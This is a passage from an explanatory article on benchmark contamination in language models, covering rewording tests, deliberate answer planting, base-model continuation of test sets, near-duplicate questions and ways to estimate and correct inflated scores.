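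A drop in accuracy across all the questions is better evidence of contamination, but the rewording itself may cause the drop. On GSM8K, average accuracy over all wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 points below accuracy on the original wording for all 13 models. Contamination is a natural suspicion because GSM8K is an old and popular benchmark, but it is also where human annotators most often disagreed that the paraphrases were equivalent, in 7.6% of pairs compared with 2.0% for TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, five of the 13 models did better on average with the paraphrases included.

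Other researchers treat a rise in score as the sign of contamination. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, had language models delete parts of 100 multiple-choice questions, rewrite the questions and add noise. They argue that a model shouldn't gain from this unless the fragments help it recall the benchmark. But seeing a question in several wordings can help for other reasons. When Faghih and colleagues had models paraphrase SimpleQA questions before answering, six out of seven answered more questions correctly, partly because most of them attempted more. If a fall and a rise can both count as signs of contamination, the direction of the change is very weak evidence.

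### A better comparison

A more convincing pattern would be a fall on public questions that does not appear on similar questions the model cannot have seen. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, write the gap between original and reworded questions as

Δ = τ + b,

where τ is the part due to earlier exposure and b is the gap that the rewording would cause anyway. To estimate b, they wrote new questions, kept them private and reworded them in the same way as the public ones.

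Opoku and Banahene cite work by Xiao and Cheng in which models with no known contamination scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased HellaSwag questions. Without a control, an auditor would have taken that drop as evidence that all of these models were contaminated.

Opoku and Banahene applied their method to five small open models from 2024 (two sizes of Qwen2.5, Phi-3-mini, SmolLM2 and OLMo 2), using 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a school science test. The gaps ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and none met their criteria for a sign of exposure. This is weak evidence against exposure because, with only 60 and 40 private questions as controls, the intervals for τ were 23 to 44 points wide. In simulations, the method flagged a true ten-point advantage in only 5 to 11% of audits.

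If a model's score falls further as questions are paraphrased further from their original wording, that would also be some evidence that it saw the originals in training. *SPENCE* (2026) reports this pattern for questions that models must translate into database queries. But more distant paraphrases may be harder to understand, so this test needs the same kind of control.

### Planting the answers

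*LeakScale* (Singh, September 2026) instead deliberately exposes a model to test material and measures how much its score rises. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible values for one setting. For example, a task might ask for all records above a threshold, which could be 3, 5, 7 or 9. The correct value is arbitrary, and a private list links it to a code printed in the task. A model that has not seen the list can only guess.

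Singh then trained two adapters for each model and programming language. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that changes how a model behaves. One adapter was trained on the answers to half of the tasks, and the other on the answers to the other half. Each answer appeared 64 times in training, in two formats. Every task therefore has one score from an adapter trained on its answer and one from an adapter that was not. The average difference between these scores is the effect of exposure, R − R₀, which the comparisons of repeated and new questions could not isolate.

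The models were Mistral 7B (version 0.3, 2024) and Gemma 4 31B (2026). The first two columns of numbers are percentages of correct answers on the original tasks, and the others are effects in percentage points.

| Model and tasks | Answer not seen | Answer seen | Effect, original wording | Effect, paraphrase | Effect, renamed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SQL | 24.83 | 28.05 | +3.2 | +3.2 | +3.3 |
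| Mistral, Python | 24.65 | 31.85 | +7.2 | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| Gemma, SQL | 25.01 | 35.67 | +10.7 | +10.3 | +5.6 |
| Gemma, Python | 24.98 | 29.24 | +4.3 | +4.1 | +4.5 |

All twelve effects are statistically distinguishable from zero, and paraphrasing the tasks hardly reduces them. Singh's experiment is therefore strong evidence that exposure caused the gains. The effect sizes are much harder to generalize to a real benchmark. Singh ran the adapters at reduced strength, and a different setting could have given larger or smaller effects. The tasks also differ from ordinary questions because no model can do better than chance on them without exposure.

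The paraphrase result is less surprising given that every version of a task contains the same code linked to the answer. A model can answer from that code alone. Two wordings of an ordinary question share no such code, although a rare name such as "Max" in *A Goofy Movie* may work in a similar way.

For factual questions, the nearest equivalent is *Hubble* (2025), a set of paired language models that differ in whether their training data included planted test items. In PopQA, a benchmark of factual questions, planting a single copy of a question raised accuracy, but accuracy on questions that were not planted rose only slightly. On another benchmark, models trained on multiple-choice versions of the questions did worse on a fill-in version as the number of copies increased. The effect of planted answers can also fade. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), answers from seven benchmarks still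 had a significant effect after much further training if they had appeared 144 times, but not if they had appeared an intermediate number of times.

None of these experiments tests a finished model whose training data are secret. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) notes that developers normally have only the contaminated model, without an otherwise identical uncontaminated one to compare it with. An outsider who trains a model on new answers can learn how it responds to them, but not what data its developers used.

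### Letting a model continue the test

Qin, Xie and colleagues looked for direct evidence that test questions had entered the training data in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026). They worked with base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Base models usually go on to write more questions in the same format, but some models wrote the next questions in the test set, which were not in their input. After answering one OpenBookQA question about school science, a model wrote 15 more, 14 of which matched test questions completely.

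A test question counts as reproduced only if the model outputs the whole question, all its options or its passage, and the reference answer. Differences in capitalization and spacing don't matter, but paraphrases and equivalent answers don't count. The table gives the percentage of test questions that each of four models from 2026 reproduced on six of the 20 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
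|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.4 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | <0.1 | <0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| DROP | 3.3 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| TriviaQA | 0.3 | <0.1 | 0.3 | <0.1 |
| WinoGrande | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |

ERNIE's OpenBookQA result is very hard to explain unless its training data contained test questions. According to *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), Baidu released the model on 5 November with its weights from the end of pre-training, so the questions must have been in the pre-training data. The model's WinoGrande figures are much weaker evidence that it trained on test questions, because that benchmark consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, and a model shown one sentence can often write the other without having seen it before.

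#### How much did the copies help?

To show how much of a score comes from these copies, Qin and colleagues recalculated the scores with every reproduced question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. Its OpenBookQA score fell from 98.6 to 14.2.

These figures are only lower bounds on what ERNIE would have scored without the copies. The other three models score between 88 and 96 on OpenBookQA without reproducing any of it, so ERNIE would surely have got many of the questions it reproduced right anyway. The published figures allow a fairer test, which compares ERNIE's accuracy on the questions it reproduced with its accuracy on the rest. Of the 500 OpenBookQA questions, ERNIE reproduced 427 and answered about 99% of them correctly in the ordinary test. It also got 71 of the other 73 right, or 97%. With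 R at 98.8 and U at 97.3, p(R − U) is only 0.854 × 1.5, or about 1.3 points.

On GPQA, the same calculation gives a much larger effect. ERNIE got 118 of the 155 reproduced questions right (76%) and 147 of the other 293 (50%), a gap of 26 points. The reproduced questions make up 34.6% of the test, so the inflation is 0.346 × 26, or about 9 points. Marking all of them wrong lowers the total score by 26 points. ERNIE's 50% on the other questions is close to the total scores of the other three models, which range from 48% to 51%.

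Both calculations assume that ERNIE had not seen the questions it failed to reproduce. If the whole test set was in its training data, U is too high and the true inflation is larger. ERNIE still got 37 of the reproduced GPQA questions wrong in the ordinary test. A model can store an item without using it to answer, a distinction that *Excess Separability* (2026) credits to Magar and Schwartz.

### What these tests can show about near-duplicates

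The continuation test can prove that the training data contained verbatim copies of test questions, but it would miss near-duplicates because it looks for exact matches. If a model had memorized "who does max voice in a goofy movie" from the Natural Questions training set and wrote it out in full, the program would find no match, because the test set has "who plays max voice" instead. The low TriviaQA figures therefore do not rule out many near-duplicates. Qin and colleagues warn that finding no matches does not show that the training data are clean.

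Other tests for copies have the same limitation. One checks whether a model assigns a benchmark's questions a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled order, but *Excess Separability* notes that it cannot detect contamination that arrived through paraphrases. In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) trained four models on 300 questions and tried to distinguish those questions from 300 others. Checking whether a model could write out the original answer options worked well, with F1 scores of 82 to 88 on MMLU, but this method also depends on the original text.

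Rewording tests are even less suitable for finding near-duplicates, because learning one wording of a question often helps a model answer another. Opoku and Banahene trained four models on the original wording of 100 GSM8K questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. A rewording test measures only the 6-point difference and misses about three-quarters of the effect, though the uncertainty is wide (50% to 113%).

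Near-duplicates in the training data are often reworded versions of test questions. When Opoku and Banahene trained two very small models on such rewordings, the gap between scores on original and reworded questions changed by −0.2 and −1.5 points, neither distinguishable from zero. In Xiao and Cheng's data, training on a paraphrased test set reversed the gap, to −9.1 points. A model that owed much of its score to near-duplicates could therefore easily pass a test based on this gap.

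Researchers can measure the effect of near-duplicates by planting reworded test questions in a model's training data and then testing it on the originals. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, did this with SQuAD questions and Pythia-160M, a small open model from 2023. They measured the probability the model assigned to each question and its answer, not whether it answered correctly. Compared with a matching run without planted data, training on exact copies shifted this measure by 1.01 standard deviations, and training on paraphrases by 0.70. Training on the answers alone had no detectable effect.

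So near-duplicates leave a weaker trace than exact copies. The number of questions needed to detect a trace grows roughly with the inverse square of its strength, so paraphrases would take about twice as many questions as exact copies ((1.01 / 0.70)² ≈ 2.1). An audit with too few questions will find nothing whether or not the model is clean. Shihab and colleagues also cite a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audits gave the right result. Their own method requires the model's probabilities, as well as examples that were in its training data and examples that were not. Outsiders generally can't get such examples for a closed model.

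## Reading a score when some of the questions repeat

Estimates of the share of test questions that have a duplicate in the training data range from 13.8% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each team counted as a duplicate. The table compares the main studies, with effects in points out of 100.

| Study | What counted as a duplicate | How the team searched | Share of test questions | What the team compared | Effect | Main rival explanation |
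|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | Paraphrase with the same answer | Annotators read training questions with similar answers | 27.5–33.6% | Repeated and other questions | 47 points higher on repeats (mean of trained systems) | Repeated questions may be easier |
| Liu and colleagues | Superficial rewording | Program, then annotators | 23–25% | Repeats and two kinds of new question | FiD 31–39 points higher on repeats (Natural Questions) | Search works less well for new questions |
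| Krishna and colleagues | "Approximately the same question" | Embeddings, then crowdworkers | 81% | Questions that a classifier did and didn't flag | 0.4 points higher on flagged questions | ROUGE-L hardly registers answer quality |
| Yu and colleagues | Same meaning and same assumptions | Embeddings, then a stricter scale | 23.1% | No scores | – | They may have sampled different questions |
| Sen and Saffari | They did not look for any | – | – | Home dataset and other datasets | 25 points lower elsewhere | Datasets differ in style and answer length |
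| Spiesberger and colleagues | Training item that suffices to solve the test item | Embeddings, then a language model | 75.9% (CodeForces), 100% (MBPP) | Models trained with and without duplicates of MuSR | 10–11 points higher on unduplicated questions | Part of the gain may be real skill |
| *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* | Matching wording | Text scan | 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions | Original and reworded questions | 7.0 points lower when reworded | Rewording can itself lower scores |

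Teams that searched by meaning found duplicates that earlier checks on wording had missed. Counting only paraphrases gives duplicate shares of 23 to 34%, while looser definitions give 76% or more. The effects on scores vary even more, from large when a short memorized answer earns full marks to almost zero when the measure doesn't separate good answers from poor ones. Only Spiesberger and colleagues compared models that differed just in whether their training data contained duplicates, so theirs is the only effect in the table that clearly comes from the training data.

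### What the score should predict

A benchmark score can be used to forecast how a system will do on a user's future questions. If a share r of those questions has a near-duplicate in the training set, the expected score is rR + (1 − r)U, where R is the score on repeated questions and U the score on the rest. On Natural Questions, FiD answers about 71% of the repeated questions correctly and about 41% of the others. The expected score is therefore 41% for a user who asks only new questions and 51%, the published score, for one who repeats training questions as often as the test set does. At r = 0.7 it rises to 62%, so the published score is too low for that user.

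Research on semantic caches, which store answers to earlier requests and reuse them for similar ones, gives some idea of how often people repeat each other. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) examines a stream of real search queries, 30% of which have no paraphrase elsewhere in the stream. Among queries with 20 or more variants in the stream, a cache could answer 96% from an earlier one. The figure is 76% for queries of eight words or more, the minimum length in Natural Questions. *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (2026) cites an estimate that about 31% of ChatGPT users' queries resemble earlier ones.

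That 31% is very close to the share of repeats in Natural Questions, but the two are different quantities. A query can repeat thousands of other users' queries and still have no counterpart among 79,000 training questions. The caching figures show that recall would help a system a lot if its training set covered what people ask, but they don't show that any benchmark's training set does.

How often questions repeat also depends on the subject. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) reports that stored answers can serve 55% of requests for code generation, 12% for conversation and 6% for medical queries. An overall score would be a poor guide for a medical service if a third of the questions were repeats.

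Recalling a learned answer is probably also less useful in practice than on a benchmark. Near-duplicate questions on a benchmark share an answer, so a system that recognizes one can safely repeat the answer it learned. Real users also ask similar questions with different answers. *TweakLLM* (2025) tested a cache on pairs of highly similar Quora questions and found that about 10% of the reused answers did not fit the new question.

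If a service gets the same mix of repeated and new questions as the test set, the total score is a better forecast of its performance than the unseen-only score, U. But an operator who knows that many requests repeat can serve those from a cache and send only the rest to the model. That operator needs U to choose a model.

### Whether anyone looked for near-duplicates by meaning

Developers often report that they removed test items from the training data, but if they only matched strings, this is little evidence that they removed near-duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed. The best filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs, and all of them together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. Many of the confirmed pairs share only an algorithm, which a string filter can't be expected to catch.

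*BenchMarker* (2026) reports a similar weakness for multiple-choice questions. Exact-match searches of training corpora agreed with human judgments of contamination much less than language-model judges with web search did. But the judges' kappa ranged from 0 to 1, depending on the search engine and the type of judge.

The table's figure of 13.8% for MMLU questions counts string matches, so it could easily miss reworded questions. The paper also gives rates for single subjects, and the highest is 66.7% for philosophy. The 513 questions cover 57 subjects, an average of nine each, so that rate is probably six questions out of nine.

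Many developers do not publish enough information for readers to judge how much the training and test data overlap. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, checked the main models of 30 developers. Four had open training data, five came with published overlap figures or a description of how the developer had filtered the data, and the other 21 had no adequate information. Zhang and colleagues did not grade the methods, so even a model with adequate information may have been checked only with a string search. They want developers to publish overlap statistics or the training data whenever they report results on a public test set.

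Disclosure had not improved much by August 2026. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) sorted contamination into five types, found no document that addressed all five, and described the lack of disclosure as near-total. However, two outside coders who applied its scheme agreed poorly (median kappa 0.21), so the detailed rates are less reliable than the general finding.

Disclosure would be more useful with a standard tool for finding duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues propose a small, openly released model that detects whether two items are semantic duplicates, and they have trained some early versions. They also want developers to report how many duplicates such a model finds.

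### When only the total and the share of repeats are known

A paper may give only the total score S, while the share of repeats p comes from somebody else's count. Since S is an average of R and U weighted by p,

U = (S − pR) / (1 − p),

with all scores written as fractions. R is unknown, but it cannot be greater than 1, and setting it to 1 gives the lowest possible U. If the repeated questions are no harder for the system than the rest, R is at least as large as U, and then U cannot be greater than S. So

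(S − p) / (1 − p) ≤ U ≤ S.

FiD's overall score on Natural Questions is S = 0.514, and the share of repeated questions is p = 0.325. The lower bound is (0.514 − 0.325) / (1 − 0.325) = 0.28, so FiD answers between 28% and 51% of the unseen questions correctly. Based on the subset scores, the figure is about 41%.

This range is wide because its lower end assumes perfect recall. The five trained systems in the 2020 study answered between 68% and 77% of repeated questions correctly, and assuming the same of a later system narrows the range. For example, RankRAG has a published total of 54.2% on Natural Questions and apparently no subset scores. The bound alone puts its unseen score between 32% and 54%, and the assumption about R narrows this to between 43% and 48%. RankRAG is newer and could have better recall than any of the five, which would put its unseen score below 43%.

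The gap between the two ends of the bound is p(1 − S) / (1 − p), so it shrinks as the total score rises. A system that scored 95% on a test with 32.5% repeats must have answered at least 93% of the unseen questions correctly, so repeats at that rate cannot be the main reason for a very high score. If 81% of the questions were repeats, a system could get the same total with as little as 74% on the unseen questions.

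BART's total score of 26.5% is smaller than the share of repeated questions, so the lower bound on its accuracy on unseen questions is zero. Based on the total alone, it could have answered only repeated questions correctly. The bound does not apply to MBPP, because every item there has a semantic duplicate and no questions are unseen.

The lower bound also depends on what counts as a repeat. With the stricter count of 23.2%, FiD's lower bound rises from 28% to 37%, but the "unseen" group then includes some looser rewordings of training questions. The bound also applies only to questions without a duplicate in the training data. If duplicates of some questions improve a model's answers to others, as they did for MuSR, U itself overestimates performance on a different test.

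### How a ranking can change

Two systems can swap ranks when the share of repeated questions changes. *WebGPT* (2021) presents a version of the language model GPT-3 that searches the web, and compares it on TriviaQA with an earlier system, UnitedQA-E. The comparison uses the labels from Lewis and colleagues, and the table gives exact-match scores.

| System | Total | Repeated | Not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
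| WebGPT | 69.5 | 86.3 | 65.3 |
| UnitedQA-E | 68.9 | 89.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3 without web search | 58.7 | 75.9 | 52.9 |

WebGPT scores 3.0 points lower than UnitedQA-E on repeated questions and 2.6 points higher on the others. If p is the share of repeated questions, the two systems would tie when 3.0p = 2.6(1 − p), or p = 46%. About a third of TriviaQA's questions are repeats, so WebGPT scores higher overall. On a test with 60% repeats, UnitedQA-E would lead by about 0.8 points. The 3.0- and 2.6-point differences are each only about one standard error if the two systems' errors are independent, so the example shows how the share of repeats can change the ranking but is weak evidence about which system is better.

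At the bottom of the 2020 results for Natural Questions, the dense nearest-neighbour baseline narrowly beats BART overall but loses to it on both groups of unseen questions.

Small leads can also depend on the wording of the questions. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini scored 94.9 on the original GSM8K problems and GPT-4.1 scored 94.0. Averaged over several wordings, GPT-4.1 mini scored 89.6 and GPT-4.1 scored 89.7.

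The main studies of repeated questions lack a control model with almost no training on the benchmark's own questions. The GPT-3 model in the last row of the WebGPT table comes close to one. Because of concerns about overlap, the WebGPT team trained it on only 256 TriviaQA questions. If repeated questions in TriviaQA have about as many near-duplicates in the training set as those in Natural Questions, fewer than 1% of TriviaQA's repeated test questions would have one among the 256. Yet the model scores 23 points higher on repeated questions than on the rest.

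The same gap, calculated from the 2020 scores, is about 31 points for FiD and 58 for BART. A large part of FiD's gap, but less than half of BART's, may therefore have nothing to do with training on TriviaQA. GPT-3 is an imperfect control, because it was trained on web text that may include trivia sites, and facts that several quiz writers use probably appear on more pages. Its 23-point gap could come from easier questions or from earlier exposure.

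### Remedies and what they cost

Lewis and colleagues recommend paying less attention to a single accuracy figure and more to different kinds of behaviour. Reporting scores by subset does this with almost no extra work for the three benchmarks they studied, since the labels are public. Subset scores are less precise, however. With 675 unseen questions in the annotated sample, a score of 41% has a standard error of 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for the full test set. The GPT-3 result also suggests that leaving out repeats may leave out easier questions, so the unseen score can understate how well a system would do on an ordinary new question. Of all the remedies, this one still gives the most benefit for the effort when the training set is known, but outsiders cannot form the subsets when the training data is private.

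Krishna and colleagues prefer to fix the data. They suggest finding paraphrases automatically and having people check them, or holding out whole topics, such as keeping all questions about sport for testing. They warn against deleting repeats from the existing test and validation sets, because by their count this would cut ELI5's 1,507 validation questions to about 290. They advise splitting the entire pool again instead.

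Scores on a new split can't be compared with scores on the old one, and every system needs retraining. Making the split also requires finding the paraphrases, which Yu and colleagues could not do reliably with automatic filters. Mahapatra and colleagues had more success with a rebuilt version of ELI5, which has much less overlap between training and validation questions. They measured the overlap with embeddings, so paraphrases that embeddings miss could remain.

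Deleting the matching training questions instead would keep the test set intact. For Natural Questions, the 2020 rates suggest this would mean deleting at most about 3,300 questions, or 4% of the training set, though someone would first have to check the 2,610 test questions that the annotators did not sample. Holding out topics requires no search for paraphrases, but it changes what the test measures. A system that fails on sport may be able to answer new questions well but know little about sport. None of these changes helps with a language model already trained on the old questions from the web.

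Testing on several datasets, as Sen and Saffari recommend, requires no new questions. They also published code that converts datasets to a shared format, which removes much of the work. Good scores on every dataset are reassuring, but a drop in score on another dataset has too many possible causes to measure memorization. Two datasets can also share questions, especially if both come from search engines or quiz sites.

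Spiesberger and colleagues suggest reporting a control benchmark from the same field alongside the main one. If a new model gains on the main benchmark but not on the control, the gain may be specific to the main benchmark. They say the model should also score well above chance on the control, which Olmo 3 did not do on TrueDetective. Their control for logic puzzles was a test of school science, so good controls are evidently hard to find. A control can also have duplicates in the training data, in which case both scores rise together. The method is better for explaining a gain than for correcting a single score.

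Replacing old questions with new ones addresses the problem more directly. Zhang and colleagues recount that GPT-4 solved all of ten CodeForces problems from before 2021 and none of a set of newer ones. The newer problems may have been harder, but that alone would not easily explain a fall from 100% to zero. Spiesberger and colleagues favour benchmarks that developers keep updating, or that draw questions at random from a growing pool.

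Zhang and colleagues note that regularly updating a test set may be too expensive in some fields, and that changing the questions makes it hard to compare scores from different years. Each new set also loses its protection against near-duplicates once developers train on later data. Even a newly written question can repeat an old one. A question written today about who voiced Max in *A Goofy Movie* will have near-duplicates in any training set that includes Natural Questions. New questions avoid this problem only when their answers depend on something that happened after training, which excludes most of what people ask.

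Keeping the test set private avoids some of these drawbacks, but the public then has to trust one organization's judgment that the questions are good. It also does nothing about near-duplicates that other people have written independently. *Benchmark Contamination* describes five types of contamination and says a private test set solves only one of them. For models trained on the web, refreshed questions about recent events are the strongest of these remedies. A control benchmark is easy to add and can help interpret older tests.
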